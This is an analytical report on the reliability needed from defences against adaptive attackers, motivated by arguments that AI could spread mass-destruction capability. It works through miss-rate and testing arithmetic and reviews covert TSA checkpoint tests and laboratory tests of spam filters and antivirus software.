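# How reliable real-world defences are against attackers who adapt

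## How reliable a defence must be when many people can attack

Airports search passengers, email providers filter spam, banks screen payments, customs officers inspect shipping containers, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states have not diverted nuclear material. None of these defences catches everything. They fail differently from a bridge or a pump because an opponent can watch what gets caught and try something else next time.

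Some writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to put the means of mass destruction, above all biological weapons and attacks on computer networks, within reach of very many people. Defences would then have to stop nearly every attempt, because a single success could be a catastrophe. The strength of this argument, called the diffusion argument, depends on how reliable defences would need to be and how reliable real ones have been.

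### The diffusion argument

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the most general form of the argument. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

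In two of Bostrom's scenarios, an attack is equally hard to carry out, but a single success does very different amounts of damage. In the first, five semi-skilled people working for a year can build a bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and most cities would probably survive. In the second, the same effort produces a biological agent that kills billions when released at a single point, and Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years. Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

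Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, focus on holes in the defence rather than the number of attackers. They observe that an attacker needs only one overlooked vulnerability, while defenders have to find and patch them all. Their concern is with systems such as power grids and water plants, where software can go unpatched for years or decades because the plant cannot stop running or the developer has gone out of business. They make an exception for frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser. They expect AI-driven attack programs to search continuously for weaknesses and adapt to defences, and they conclude that governments should limit the spread of any technology that favours the attacker and can do catastrophic harm.

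In the LessWrong post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, Choussat argues more bluntly that nobody could "reliably defend" against cheap and widely distributed offensive technology, so a central authority has to keep it from spreading. Choussat also claims that as threats and actors multiply, spending on defence must grow exponentially while attackers' spending grows only linearly, because attackers can aim at whatever the defender has neglected. Choussat gives the example of an attacker who launches two pandemics at once, but does not derive the growth rates.

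Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might sharply increase the number of attackers. Today, few people have both the ability and the motive to release a plague, because someone with the ability probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. AI help would give the same ability to people who have the motive but lack the discipline. Even if that motive is extremely rare, Amodei writes, "it only has to materialize once". Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk across millions of people and a few years.

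The ability to hack, at least, does seem to be spreading. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that nobody can now reserve powerful offensive tools for benign users. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, trail the best closed models by about six months, according to Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. This is evidence about who could attack, but it doesn't show how many people would, and the arithmetic is sensitive to that number.

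### Terms

- An *attempt* is one try at getting an attack past a defence, whether or not it succeeds. An undercover tester who carries a dummy bomb into a checkpoint makes one attempt.
- The *miss rate* is the share of attempts that a defence fails to stop. A filter that lets through 3 of every 100 scam emails has a miss rate of 3% and a detection rate of 97%.
- A *false alarm* is a harmless item or person that a defence wrongly flags, such as a genuine card payment that a bank blocks because its customer is abroad.
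- The *denominator* is whatever a failure rate is a share of. If 10 of every 10,000 payments are fraudulent and a bank stops 5 of them, successful fraud is 0.05% of all payments, but the miss rate is 50%.
- A *layer* is one of several defences that an attack must pass in turn, such as the code that a website texts to a user after the password.
- An *adaptive adversary* is an attacker who observes a defence and changes method in response, like a spammer who rewords a message until the filter lets it through.

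Choosing the right denominator causes the most trouble in practice. In the bank example, the figure that makes the defence look better differs from the relevant one by a factor of a thousand, and only the relevant one, 50%, can be used in the formulas below.

False alarms matter because any defence can reach a miss rate of zero by flagging everyone. Suppose one traveller in a million is an attacker. A checkpoint with a false-alarm rate of just 1% then pulls aside about 10,000 innocent people for each attacker it might find, and staff who have searched thousands of innocent people tend to lower the machine's sensitivity. Defenders could tolerate more false alarms if each one took less work to check. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a mathematical study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests that defenders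 of computer networks could set alerts to trigger more easily if AI did much of the checking.

### The chance that every attempt fails

Let m be the miss rate and N the number of attempts. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − m. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the result of the next, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that all N fail is

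(1 − m)^N ≈ e^(−Nm)

The approximation works for small m because the natural logarithm of 1 − m is then very close to −m. Nm is the average number of successes to expect. Lohn's study extends the same expression to several layers to calculate the chance that at least one cyberattack gets through.

Suppose a defender wants a 95% chance that no attempt succeeds. Setting e^(−Nm) equal to 0.95 gives Nm ≈ 0.051. The defence can therefore allow an average of about one-twentieth of a success over all N attempts, so its miss rate can be at most about 0.051/N.

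| Attempts | Highest miss rate for a 95% chance of no success | Roughly one miss in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 200,000 |

Given a known miss rate, the same formula also gives the chance that a defence stops every attempt. If the miss rate is 30%, the chance of stopping ten attempts in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. (The approximation gives 5%, so rates this high need the exact formula.) An attacker has a 51% chance of getting past that defence within two tries. Much better defences also fail against enough attempts. One that stops 99% of attempts has a 0.004% chance of stopping a thousand in a row, and one that stops 99.9% has a 37% chance.

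From here on, this report measures defences against a miss rate of 0.005%, which gives a 95% chance that none of 1,000 attempts succeeds. Both the 95% and the 1,000 are conventions. Nobody knows how many attempts to expect, but there would be 1,000 if, for example, 100 million people had a capability, one in a million of them wanted to use it for mass murder, and each of those tried ten times. Changing any of these invented figures tenfold would also change the required miss rate tenfold.

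The choice of 95% matters less than it may seem to. A defender who accepted a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe would still need a miss rate of about 0.07%, and one who wanted a 99% chance would need 0.001%. Some would call even a 99% chance reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton was asked what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable in the first atomic test, and he answered three in a million. They want society to keep the risk of losing control of AI near that level. Meeting Compton's threshold over 1,000 attempts would require a miss rate of about one in 330 million.

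The yardstick is therefore lenient when a single miss would be catastrophic, because it allows a 5% chance of at least one miss in a thousand attempts. Attackers also don't stop at a thousand. At the same miss rate, the chance of stopping every attempt falls to 61% over ten thousand attempts.

### How much testing it takes to show 0.005%

A defence might meet the yardstick even if nobody can show that it does. Surgeons have long faced a similar problem, because an operation that has not yet killed anyone may still be dangerous. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 statistical note, urged them to learn a rule that the Canadian statistician Hanley had published in 1983. Under this rule, if none of n patients has suffered an event, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n.

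The rule comes from the formula above, with trials in place of attacks. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of n trials without a miss is about e^(−nm). That chance drops to 5% when nm reaches 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. A defence with a miss rate higher than 3/n would get through n trials without a miss less than 5% of the time.

Showing that the miss rate is no higher than 0.005% therefore takes 60,000 trials without a miss (3 divided by 0.00005). If there is one miss, the total rises to about 95,000. A team running twenty realistic trials every day would need more than eight years to complete 60,000, and by then both the defence and the attacks would have changed. A hundred trials without a miss only rule out miss rates above 3%, which is 600 times 0.005%.

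The rule also requires independent trials, two possible outcomes, and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook. A constant probability is the hardest condition to meet against an adversary who adapts, so sixty thousand trials of last year's methods are strong evidence about those methods but not necessarily about new ones.

Clean records from ordinary operation are even weaker evidence, because the successful attacks may be the ones that nobody noticed. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who meet a report of zero harmful events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. The first question is hard for a customs service or a bank to answer if it counts only the attacks that came to light, because it can't tell how many it missed, whereas a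 tester knows what went in and can count the misses.

However, 3/n is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that people who use the bound in later decisions, out of caution, can be misled. They recommend starting with a candid statement of what one already knows about the event (a prior, in statistics) and updating it with the results of the trials.

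Suppose a defence has stopped every attack in 1,000 trials and will now face 1,000 real attempts. Using the upper bound of 0.3% as its miss rate gives a 5% chance that it stops them all. Assuming before the trials that every miss rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely gives a 50% chance. Under that assumption, reaching 95% would take about 19,000 trials without a miss, rather than 60,000. But the assumption is itself arbitrary, and Winkler and colleagues note that different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice. Solid knowledge of how a defence works could reduce the number of trials much further, but without it, testing requires tens of thousands.

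### What happens when the assumptions fail

Real attempts are seldom independent, because attackers copy one another. Lohn points to worms (programs that spread by themselves) and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which repeat the same technique a huge number of times. Against a given target, these attempts typically all fail or all succeed.

On average, this copying helps the defender. Suppose that, for each technique, there is a 1% chance that a defence cannot detect it. If a thousand attackers all use the same technique, there is a 99% chance that they all fail, but that chance falls to 0.004% if each invents a new one. Copying therefore lets the defender tolerate a higher miss rate, though when the defence does fail, it fails against everybody at once. Lohn worries that AI agents may be creative enough to make each attempt different, in which case the formula would apply again.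 The same study finds that, where layers are independent, a small increase in their number can offset exponential growth in attempts, which is roughly the reverse of Choussat's claim about cost.

If the miss rate changes over time, the required reliability can rise or fall, depending on whether attackers or defenders learn faster. The overall risk then depends on the sum of the miss rates over all the attempts. Suppose a defence starts at the yardstick, and attackers learn enough to double its miss rate with every hundred attempts. The chance that a thousand attempts all fail drops from 95% to about 0.6%, even though the miss rate in the final hundred is still only 2.6%. Lohn considers an extreme case, in which a defence stops the attacker's first probe but the attacker then knows for certain how to beat it. A miss rate measured on first attempts is almost useless for predicting how well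 a defence will hold up against such an attacker.

Lohn argues that defenders who discover an intruder can see which defences failed and repair them, and that a patch made in response to one attacker also shuts out others who had found the same flaw. Alexander applies similar reasoning to governments, arguing that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and that the first small AI-assisted attack would bring a drastic response. If that is right, the miss rate and the number of attempts would both fall before the worst attacks became possible. The main weakness, which Alexander concedes, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no small attack in the interval to serve as a warning.

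The last assumption is that every success is catastrophic, and relaxing it always lowers the reliability a defence needs. If only one success in a hundred leads to catastrophe, the tolerable miss rate for 1,000 attempts rises a hundredfold, to 0.5%. Past attacks offer some evidence that not every success is catastrophic. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo got sarin nerve gas past every defence and into the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Amodei puts the dead at 14. Choussat, in *AI and Cheap Weapons*, attributes the limited toll to contamination that left the gas too weak to kill on a mass scale. Alexander notes that the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero. But expert help from an AI might prevent mistakes like Aum Shinrikyo's, so a larger share of successes could be catastrophic just as attempts became more common.

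Sometimes harm builds up over many successful attacks, none of them decisive. Choussat cites the drone attacks on Ukraine, where just 20% of the drones survived but still took out a third of the electrical grid in a week. A defender in that position has to limit the total damage and can tolerate some misses, though evidently not one in five. In Bostrom's biological scenario, the defender can't tolerate any misses, because the first release is decisive.

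## Covert tests of airport and building checkpoints

The most direct way to measure a miss rate is to attack the defence and count what gets through. Undercover testers in the United States have carried dummy weapons into airport checkpoints for decades, and they do the same at the entrances of federal buildings. In most rounds with public results, staff missed at least a fifth of the items, and in one they missed nearly all.

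### How a covert test works

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs and tests the checkpoints at American airports. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, watched 26 of its covert tests for *Aviation Security* (GAO, 2019). Planners first write a scenario that specifies the item, such as a gun or a simulated bomb, and whether to hide it on the tester's body, in a carry-on bag or in checked luggage. A tester then poses as a passenger and tries to get the item through. Some testers have a prepared story about the purpose of their trip.

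TSA counts a detection only if staff recognise the item and keep it out of the area beyond the checkpoint, so an alarm alone is not enough. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent who set off a metal detector but still got through because the screener doing the pat-down missed a fake bomb taped to the agent's back.

A covert test's result means little if staff know that the test is under way. One of TSA's two testing offices tells an airport's security director only just before it starts, tests several checkpoints at once, and leaves after the first round, because word spreads. Staff are more likely to find out about locally run tests. At one airport GAO's auditors saw the official in charge of testing standing at the checkpoint, and at another a screener told them that staff often recognise a test because the testers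 always use the same bag. Screeners passed every locally run test that the auditors watched, but failed many of those run by visiting teams. In national data on about 15,600 tests from late 2016 to early 2018, GAO also found that visiting teams recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than local teams did. Defense Daily (2009) reported that a message on a TSA network had described a team of testers to staff, including that they travelled as a couple.

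TSA tests its own checkpoints, and GAO and the inspector general of TSA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, run separate tests. Neither of these two is accountable for how well the checkpoints perform, so their figures are more trustworthy than those from TSA's local teams.

### Results at American airports

Before 2002, private companies screened passengers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested the screeners. GAO's *Aviation Security* (1987), an earlier audit with the same title, reports that screeners missed 496 of 2,419 test items at major airports, or about 20%. Detection rates ranged from 34% in the worst region to 99% in the best. Even the best region's miss rate of 1% was 200 times the yardstick of 0.005%.

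The public figures for the months after September 11, 2001 come from leaks. The Transportation Department's inspector general tested 32 airports between November 2001 and early February 2002. Screeners missed 70% of knives, 60% of simulated explosives and 30% of guns, according to an anonymous source cited in CBS News' *Airport Security Gets An 'F'*. The overall miss rate was 48%, according to Government Executive's *Airport security has nowhere to go but up, experts say* (2002). TSA took over the checkpoints on February 17. That June, its own testers ran 387 tests at 32 airports, and screeners missed about a quarter of the fake guns and bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airport Security Flaws Bring Criticism*.

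The next public figures, from tests between late 2005 and autumn 2006, were much worse. Screeners missed 75% of fake bombs at Los Angeles and 60% at Chicago O'Hare, but only 20% at San Francisco, where a private company did the screening. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Screeners Not Finding Most Fake Bombs* (2007), the figures leaked to *USA Today* and TSA then confirmed them. Police Magazine (2007) reported 70 tests at Los Angeles and 75 at O'Hare.

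TSA said the tests had become harder. A spokeswoman said in AviationPros' *Tougher TSA bomb tests raise stakes for screeners* that in the early rounds, agents would put a gun or a large assembled bomb in an otherwise empty briefcase. By 2006 they were hiding detonators in back braces and smearing plastic explosive on shoelaces. This explanation is plausible, so the rise from a quarter to three-quarters is weak evidence that screeners had got worse.

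The best-known result dates from 2015, when the Homeland Security inspector general's testers got fake explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. Officials briefed on the tests leaked that figure to Fishel and colleagues at ABC News, and other officials confirmed it to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. In *TSA*, a statement to Congress, the inspector general, Roth (2015), gave no rate because the results were secret, but called them "disappointing and troubling" and consistent at all eight airports. Roth's count of airports is more reliable than the "dozens" ABC had reported. Roth told another hearing that the result did not surprise TSA because its internal tests had already shown much the same, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

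The evidence for the 2017 round is thinner. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, quote an anonymous source who said that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time. When ABC News asked whether the rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." The source called this an improvement on 2015. The department officially confirmed only that the inspectors had found vulnerabilities and made eight recommendations, which TSA accepted.

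No miss rate from the 2025 round is public. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the Department of Homeland Security classified a key finding as Top Secret and let only 13 people see it. None of them were leaders of TSA, the agency that would have to fix the problem. The finding apparently concerned shoes. In July 2025 the Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, had let passengers keep them on, and the inspector general concluded that many scanners could not detect threats in footwear, according to International Business Times UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. Noem told lawmakers that TSA had carried out all the recommendations. In March 2026 the inspector general replied that nobody had sent evidence of this, and the recommendations remained open.

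### Results at federal buildings

Guards at federal buildings miss about half of the prohibited items in covert tests, which is near the middle of the range of airport results. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports that investigators tried 27 times in 2024 to carry a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife into 14 buildings. The Federal Protective Service's contract guards caught 14 of the 27 items. The service's own records of nearly 500 covert tests from 2020 to 2023 also show a miss rate of about half. GAO warns that its 14 buildings were not a representative sample and that the service recorded its results inconsistently. Still, the agreement between the two sets of tests is some evidence that the figure is roughly right.

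The table gives each miss rate with a 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well if the attempts were a random sample. A dash means the number of tests is not public.

| Tests | Missed | 95% interval | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, major airports, published 1987 | 496 of 2,419 | 19–22% | Official |
| 32 airports, 2001–2002 | 48% | – | Leak |
| TSA, 32 airports, June 2002 | About 25% of 387 | 21–30% | Press report |
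| Los Angeles, 2005–2006 | 75% of 70 | 64–84% | Leak, confirmed by TSA |
| Chicago O'Hare, 2005–2006 | 60% of 75 | 49–70% | Leak, confirmed by TSA |
| San Francisco, 2005–2006 | 20% | – | Leak, confirmed by TSA |
| Inspector general, eight airports, 2015 | 67 of 70 | 88–98.5% | Leak, confirmed by unnamed officials |
| Inspector general, 2017 | Near 80% | – | Leak, one unnamed source |
| GAO, federal buildings, 2024 | 13 of 27 | 31–66% | Official |
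| Federal Protective Service, 2020–2023 | About half of nearly 500 | 46–54% | Official |

These samples are too small to show that a checkpoint meets the 0.005% yardstick, since by the 3/n rule even a perfect score in 70 tests would only have ruled out miss rates above about 4%. They are easily large enough to show that a checkpoint falls short, because the lowest figure in the last column of intervals, 19%, is nearly 4,000 times the yardstick.

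### Why miss rates stay high

A screener can work for years without seeing a real bomb, but practice with fake ones seems to help. San Francisco's screeners, who found about 80% of the fake bombs, were tested several times a day. Schneier's *New TSA Report* quotes the leaked TSA report, which credits constant testing with making screeners more suspicious and better at recognising bomb parts. But San Francisco's screeners also had a different employer from O'Hare's, and O'Hare's checkpoints were too crowded and too wide to supervise properly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice. TSA introduced daily tests at every checkpoint in 2007, yet in 2015 screeners missed 67 of 70 test items. Either practice helps less than the San Francisco result suggests, or screeners learn little from tests they can recognise by the bag.

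The speed of screening also affects detection. GAO's 2019 audit describes X-ray operators who repeatedly failed to tell whether certain kinds of object were dangerous because the images took so much time and mental effort to interpret. TSA responded by having passengers take large electronics out of their bags, which gives a clearer image, and detection improved in trials. Roth criticised TSA for doing the opposite with managed inclusion, which sent randomly chosen passengers through the quick lanes meant for people it had already vetted. TSA's own 2016 risk assessment included 20 attack scenarios that used those lanes, but its performance testers included the lanes in only one of the 30 scenarios they planned for the following year.

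Fatigue and poor working conditions probably contribute to misses, though it is hard to say how much. In 2000, GAO blamed misses partly on turnover, which often exceeded 100% a year at large airports. Screeners there could earn more at the airport's fast-food restaurants. Turnover was about 50% in the other countries GAO examined, where performance may also have been better. Staffing problems continued after the federal takeover. CBS News reported that more than 450 officers had left during a funding lapse in early 2026, after 40 days without pay.

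Even an alert screener can't see what a scanner doesn't show, as the inspector general's finding about shoes illustrates. Roth blamed the 2015 results on technology and procedures as well as human error. A 2014 audit by the same office found that TSA had spent over $550 million on screening checked baggage since 2009 without improving it, and that TSA could not independently check whether its explosive detectors were working to the required standard.

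Defenders could learn from each failed test, as Lohn argues they can from each intruder they catch. TSA has been slow to do so. In 2008, GAO found that the agency had no systematic way to make sure that anyone considered its testers' recommendations. In 2015, TSA set up a process for fixing vulnerabilities, and its testers submitted nine, three of them directly about checkpoint or baggage screening. By September 2018, the process had resolved none. TSA had closed one because an office had changed its policy outside the process, and three had waited four to seven months for anyone to take charge of them. The process had still not closed any of the nine by June 2019, according to GAO testimony (2019).

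The procedures have since improved. TSA must now name someone responsible for each vulnerability within 60 days, review progress every quarter and refer delays to its leaders. TSA also found that its existing test results were too unreliable for national analysis, and in March 2020 it began a new programme with standard items and specially trained teams. GAO's web page for *Aviation Security* (2019) lists all of the report's recommendations as implemented. That is good evidence that TSA now has deadlines, but it doesn't establish that anyone fixed the nine vulnerabilities. In 2025 the department withheld the central finding from TSA, so the deadlines didn't help.

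### What the tests cannot show

A miss rate from a covert test applies to the methods that the testers used, and TSA has long complained that these are unrealistically good. According to Fishel and colleagues, John Pistole, who ran the agency in 2013, called the testers "super terrorists" who know the screening procedures exactly and can hide things better than any real terrorist. The complaint is partly justified for TSA's own teams, which build tests around known procedures, but much less so for the 2015 round. Naylor (2015) reported from the hearing that Roth's testers were auditors without special knowledge or training, who used a variety of hiding methods. It isn't clear that a determined attacker with months to prepare would do worse than they did.

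Other biases make screeners look better than they are. These include tip-offs about tests and the fact that testers rarely get to adapt as an attacker would, by watching which items staff catch and returning with something else. An adaptive attacker would have noticed the 2025 change in the rule on shoes, since passengers could see it.

The intervals in the table cover only chance variation. They don't account for differences between hiding places, and rounds in which the testers used different methods are still not comparable. Leaks also distort the picture, because a shocking result is more likely to reach a newspaper than a good one. Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*, counted eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening by the inspector general's office since 2004, and most of their numerical results are not public. The true average could therefore be better than the famous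 figures. This bias is less likely to affect the official results of 20% and about 50%.

Finally, covert tests cover only the step of getting a weapon past a checkpoint. To carry out an attack, the attacker may still have to assemble a bomb, detonate it or break into a cockpit.

### Whether weak screening still deters

TSA mainly defends the checkpoint as one layer among several. In a November 2026 reply to Rahmanan (2026), in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, it pointed to shared intelligence, dog teams and unpredictable extra measures, and to the thousands of prohibited items that its officers find each year, including a knife in a toothpaste tube and a smoke grenade in a jar of peanut butter. The finds are real, but they don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many prohibited items officers missed.

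The appeal to layers is stronger, but it requires the other layers to be very reliable. If a checkpoint misses half of all attempts, the remaining defences must together miss only one in 10,000 to bring the overall miss rate down to 0.005%. Roth doubted that intelligence could achieve this. It had uncovered some plots that screening could not have, such as the 2006 plan to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives. But 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 11 were unknown to the intelligence agencies, and Roth concluded that there was no easy substitute for the checkpoint.

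Bruce Schneier, the security technologist who coined the phrase "security theater" to describe TSA, told Rahmanan that the most important improvements since September 11 were reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who know that they must fight back. Both make it much harder for even an armed attacker to use a plane as a missile. Passengers can sometimes also stop a bombing, which cockpit doors can't. Roth credits passengers and crew with stopping Richard Reid, who had boarded a flight to Miami with explosives in his shoes. Aviation professor Jeffrey Price thinks Schneier relies too heavily on passengers, because they may not realise that a hijacking is under way and the next attackers could bring guns or explosives instead of knives.

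Roth and Schneier disagree about how good a checkpoint has to be. Roth told Congress that TSA had to catch every genuine threat, while a terrorist has to succeed only once. Schneier argues in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (2015) that screeners need only be "good enough". A traveller caught with a bomb loses it and probably goes to prison, so nobody will base a plot on getting one through if there is a decent chance of being caught. On this view a 50% miss rate is tolerable, but Schneier thought 95% was too high because an attacker could then plan on success.

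Simple arithmetic supports Schneier for plots that involve several people. Suppose that four attackers must each get a weapon through, their chances are independent, and a single arrest ends the plot. The chance that all four get through is 84% at the 2015 miss rate, 6% at a 50% miss rate, and below 0.2% at San Francisco's 20%. A lone attacker with one bomb has a chance equal to the miss rate. Some of Schneier's readers objected that people who intend to die have little to fear from arrest. Another replied that such people do fear decades in a cell and public ridicule.

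The strongest argument for deterrence is that it can work even when detection is poor. James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Airport tests reveal major security flaws* that screening was always meant largely to keep amateurs out and discourage professionals. Price points out that hijackings of American airliners fell steeply after universal screening began in 1973, when the equipment was primitive, while accepting that attacks that never took place are hard to count. Attackers also don't know the true miss rate, and may fear the checkpoint more than the test results justify. Leaks of bad results reduce that fear, which is one good reason to classify test results.

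The absence of another September 11 is consistent with this account, but also with others. With a miss rate of 50%, five independent attempts would have a 97% chance of getting at least one weapon past the checkpoint. Very few people can have tried, unless the weapons went unused or the attacks failed later. Screening may have deterred others from trying, or few people may ever have wanted to attack a plane.

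Deterrence of this kind lowers the number of attempts but not the miss rate. If a checkpoint misses half of what it should catch, a 95% chance that no attacker gets through requires an expected number of attempts of about 0.1, or roughly a one-in-ten chance that anybody tries.

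## Laboratory tests of spam filters and antivirus software

A laboratory can send a spam filter nearly 100,000 spam emails in about two weeks, compared with the 70 attempts that the inspector general's testers made on American airports in 2015. That is enough to measure miss rates close to the yardstick of 0.005%. The best filters have miss rates within a factor of three of that yardstick, far closer than any checkpoint. But most of the attacks in these tests are mass-produced, and antivirus products miss many more when the tester imitates a hacker targeting a particular victim.

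### How a spam filter decides

A spam filter first checks where a message came from. It looks up the sending server on lists of known spammers and uses three standards to check that the message came from the domain in the sender's address, such as atlassian.net. Under SPF, the domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature to each message, and DMARC sets out what the recipient's server should do with messages that fail these checks.

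The filter then examines the content using a statistical model, trained on past spam and genuine email, that weighs features such as wording, layout and links. In the simplest version, a phrase that is 20 times as common in spam as in genuine email multiplies the odds that the message is spam by 20. The filter also compares links with lists of malicious sites, and may pass attachments to an antivirus engine. It combines this evidence into a score and blocks the message if the score is above a threshold.

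### How antivirus software decides

Antivirus software gets several chances to stop an attack. It can block a malicious web address before the page loads, scan a file when it arrives, and watch a program while it runs. The oldest kind of scan looks for signatures, which are patterns of code from malware the vendor has already analysed. Newer products also use machine learning to recognise unfamiliar files that resemble known malware, and they look files up on the vendor's servers ("the cloud"). If a malicious program still runs, the product can stop it when it does something suspicious, such as encrypting the user's documents, and may be able to undo the changes.

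AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) shows how much online scanning and detection at run time add to offline scanning. In March 2026 the Austrian testing laboratory had 20 home antivirus products scan 10,000 malicious files, first offline and then online, and ran every file that a product's scans had missed. A run counted as a miss if the product failed to prevent or reverse all of the malware's changes within a set time. On average, the products missed 8.8% of the files offline, 3.2% online, and 0.21% after the remaining files were run. According to AV-Comparatives, keeping some detection rules in the cloud also makes it harder for malware authors to adapt to them quickly.

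The stages within a product work as layers, but a second product doesn't necessarily add an independent layer, because vendors license one another's engines. Avast, AVG and Norton all use Avast's engine. Each missed three of the 10,000 files, and all three raised false alarms on the same nine harmless programs, so installing two of them would probably add very little protection.

### Results for spam filters

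Virus Bulletin, a British organisation that tests security products, ran its filter test for 16 days in May 2026. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports the results for ten commercial filters and an open-source one, Rspamd. The 97,781 spam emails came from three suppliers of live spam. The laboratory passed each one to all the filters simultaneously as it arrived, and mixed in 1,177 genuine emails and 53 newsletters.

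Most spam is only a nuisance, so the laboratory also scored two more dangerous groups separately. In the table, "phishing" covers the 11,004 spam emails that linked to a phishing or malware site, and "malware" the 3,461 that had a malicious attachment. (Phishing tricks people into giving away passwords or money.)

| Filter | Spam missed | Phishing missed | Malware missed | Genuine emails blocked |
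|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoSpamProxy | 0.012% | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| SEPPmail.cloudfilter | 0.018% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0 |
| Bitdefender | 0.018% | 0.06% | 0 | 0 |
| N-able (two filters with equal scores) | 0.026% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0 |
| FortiMail | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| Coro | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.03% | 0 |
| Bluepex | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.06% | 0 |
| Zoho Mail | 0.61% | 0.48% | 0.03% | 0 |
| Rspamd Premium | 7.0% | 5.9% | 8.4% | 2 |
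| Rspamd (open-source) | 32% | 45% | 38% | 39 |

The best filter, NoSpamProxy, missed about 12 spam emails, a miss rate roughly two and a half times the yardstick. At that rate, it would have an 88% chance of stopping all of 1,000 spam emails drawn at random from the same stream. Twelve misses put the true rate for that stream between about 0.006% and 0.02%, so NoSpamProxy probably fell just short of the yardstick. Luck probably also helped its result, since it was the best of eleven filters.

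There is less evidence on false alarms because the laboratory sent about 83 spam emails for every genuine one. A filter that blocked none of the 1,177 genuine emails could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 0.25%, or one email in 400. Zoho Mail blocked no ordinary emails but blocked two of the 53 newsletters.

Scores also change from one round to the next. An earlier *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2025) covered a test in August 2025. Eight commercial filters took part in both rounds, and seven missed a larger share of phishing in 2026. SEPPmail.cloudfilter stopped all 30,353 phishing emails in 2025 but missed about three of 11,004 the next time. Rspamd's miss rate for phishing rose from 4% to 45%. A filter's score is therefore good evidence of how well it stopped spam during the fortnight of the test, but weaker evidence of how well it will do a year later.

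### Results for antivirus software

AV-Comparatives also runs a Real-World Protection Test, in which each product faces live malicious web addresses and can use all its defences. In AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), sixteen business products each faced 200 cases. Protection rates ranged from 95.5% to 100%, and each product raised between 0 and 16 false alarms. Two products, Bitdefender and Elastic, had perfect scores. By the 3/n rule, a perfect score on 200 cases supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 1.5%, a limit 300 times the yardstick.

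With sixteen products in the test, some perfect scores are likely by luck. If every product had a true miss rate of 1%, each would have a 13% chance of a perfect score, and on average about two of the sixteen would get one. The next two months of testing suggest that luck played a part. AV-Comparatives' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up* (2026) gives the best results over 400 cases, including the first 200. Bitdefender, Elastic and Kaspersky shared first place with 99.8%, or one miss each. Bitdefender and Elastic, which had perfect scores on the first 200 cases, each missed one of the second 200, while Kaspersky's only miss was in the first 200.

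Home products seem to do about as well. *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), a discussion on the MalwareTips forum, quotes scores from the laboratory's 400-case consumer test. Microsoft Defender blocked 99% of the threats with no false alarms, and ESET blocked 98.5% with two.

The test with 10,000 files measures low miss rates much better. F-Secure and TotalAV, which share an engine, did best with two misses each. Their miss rate of 0.02% is four times the yardstick. Trend Micro did worst with 91 misses, or 0.91%. False alarms ranged from two for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda.

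### Trading misses for false alarms

A vendor can lower the score at which its product blocks something, which reduces misses without improving the product. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) calls a high malware detection score "effortless" for a vendor that accepts the false alarms.

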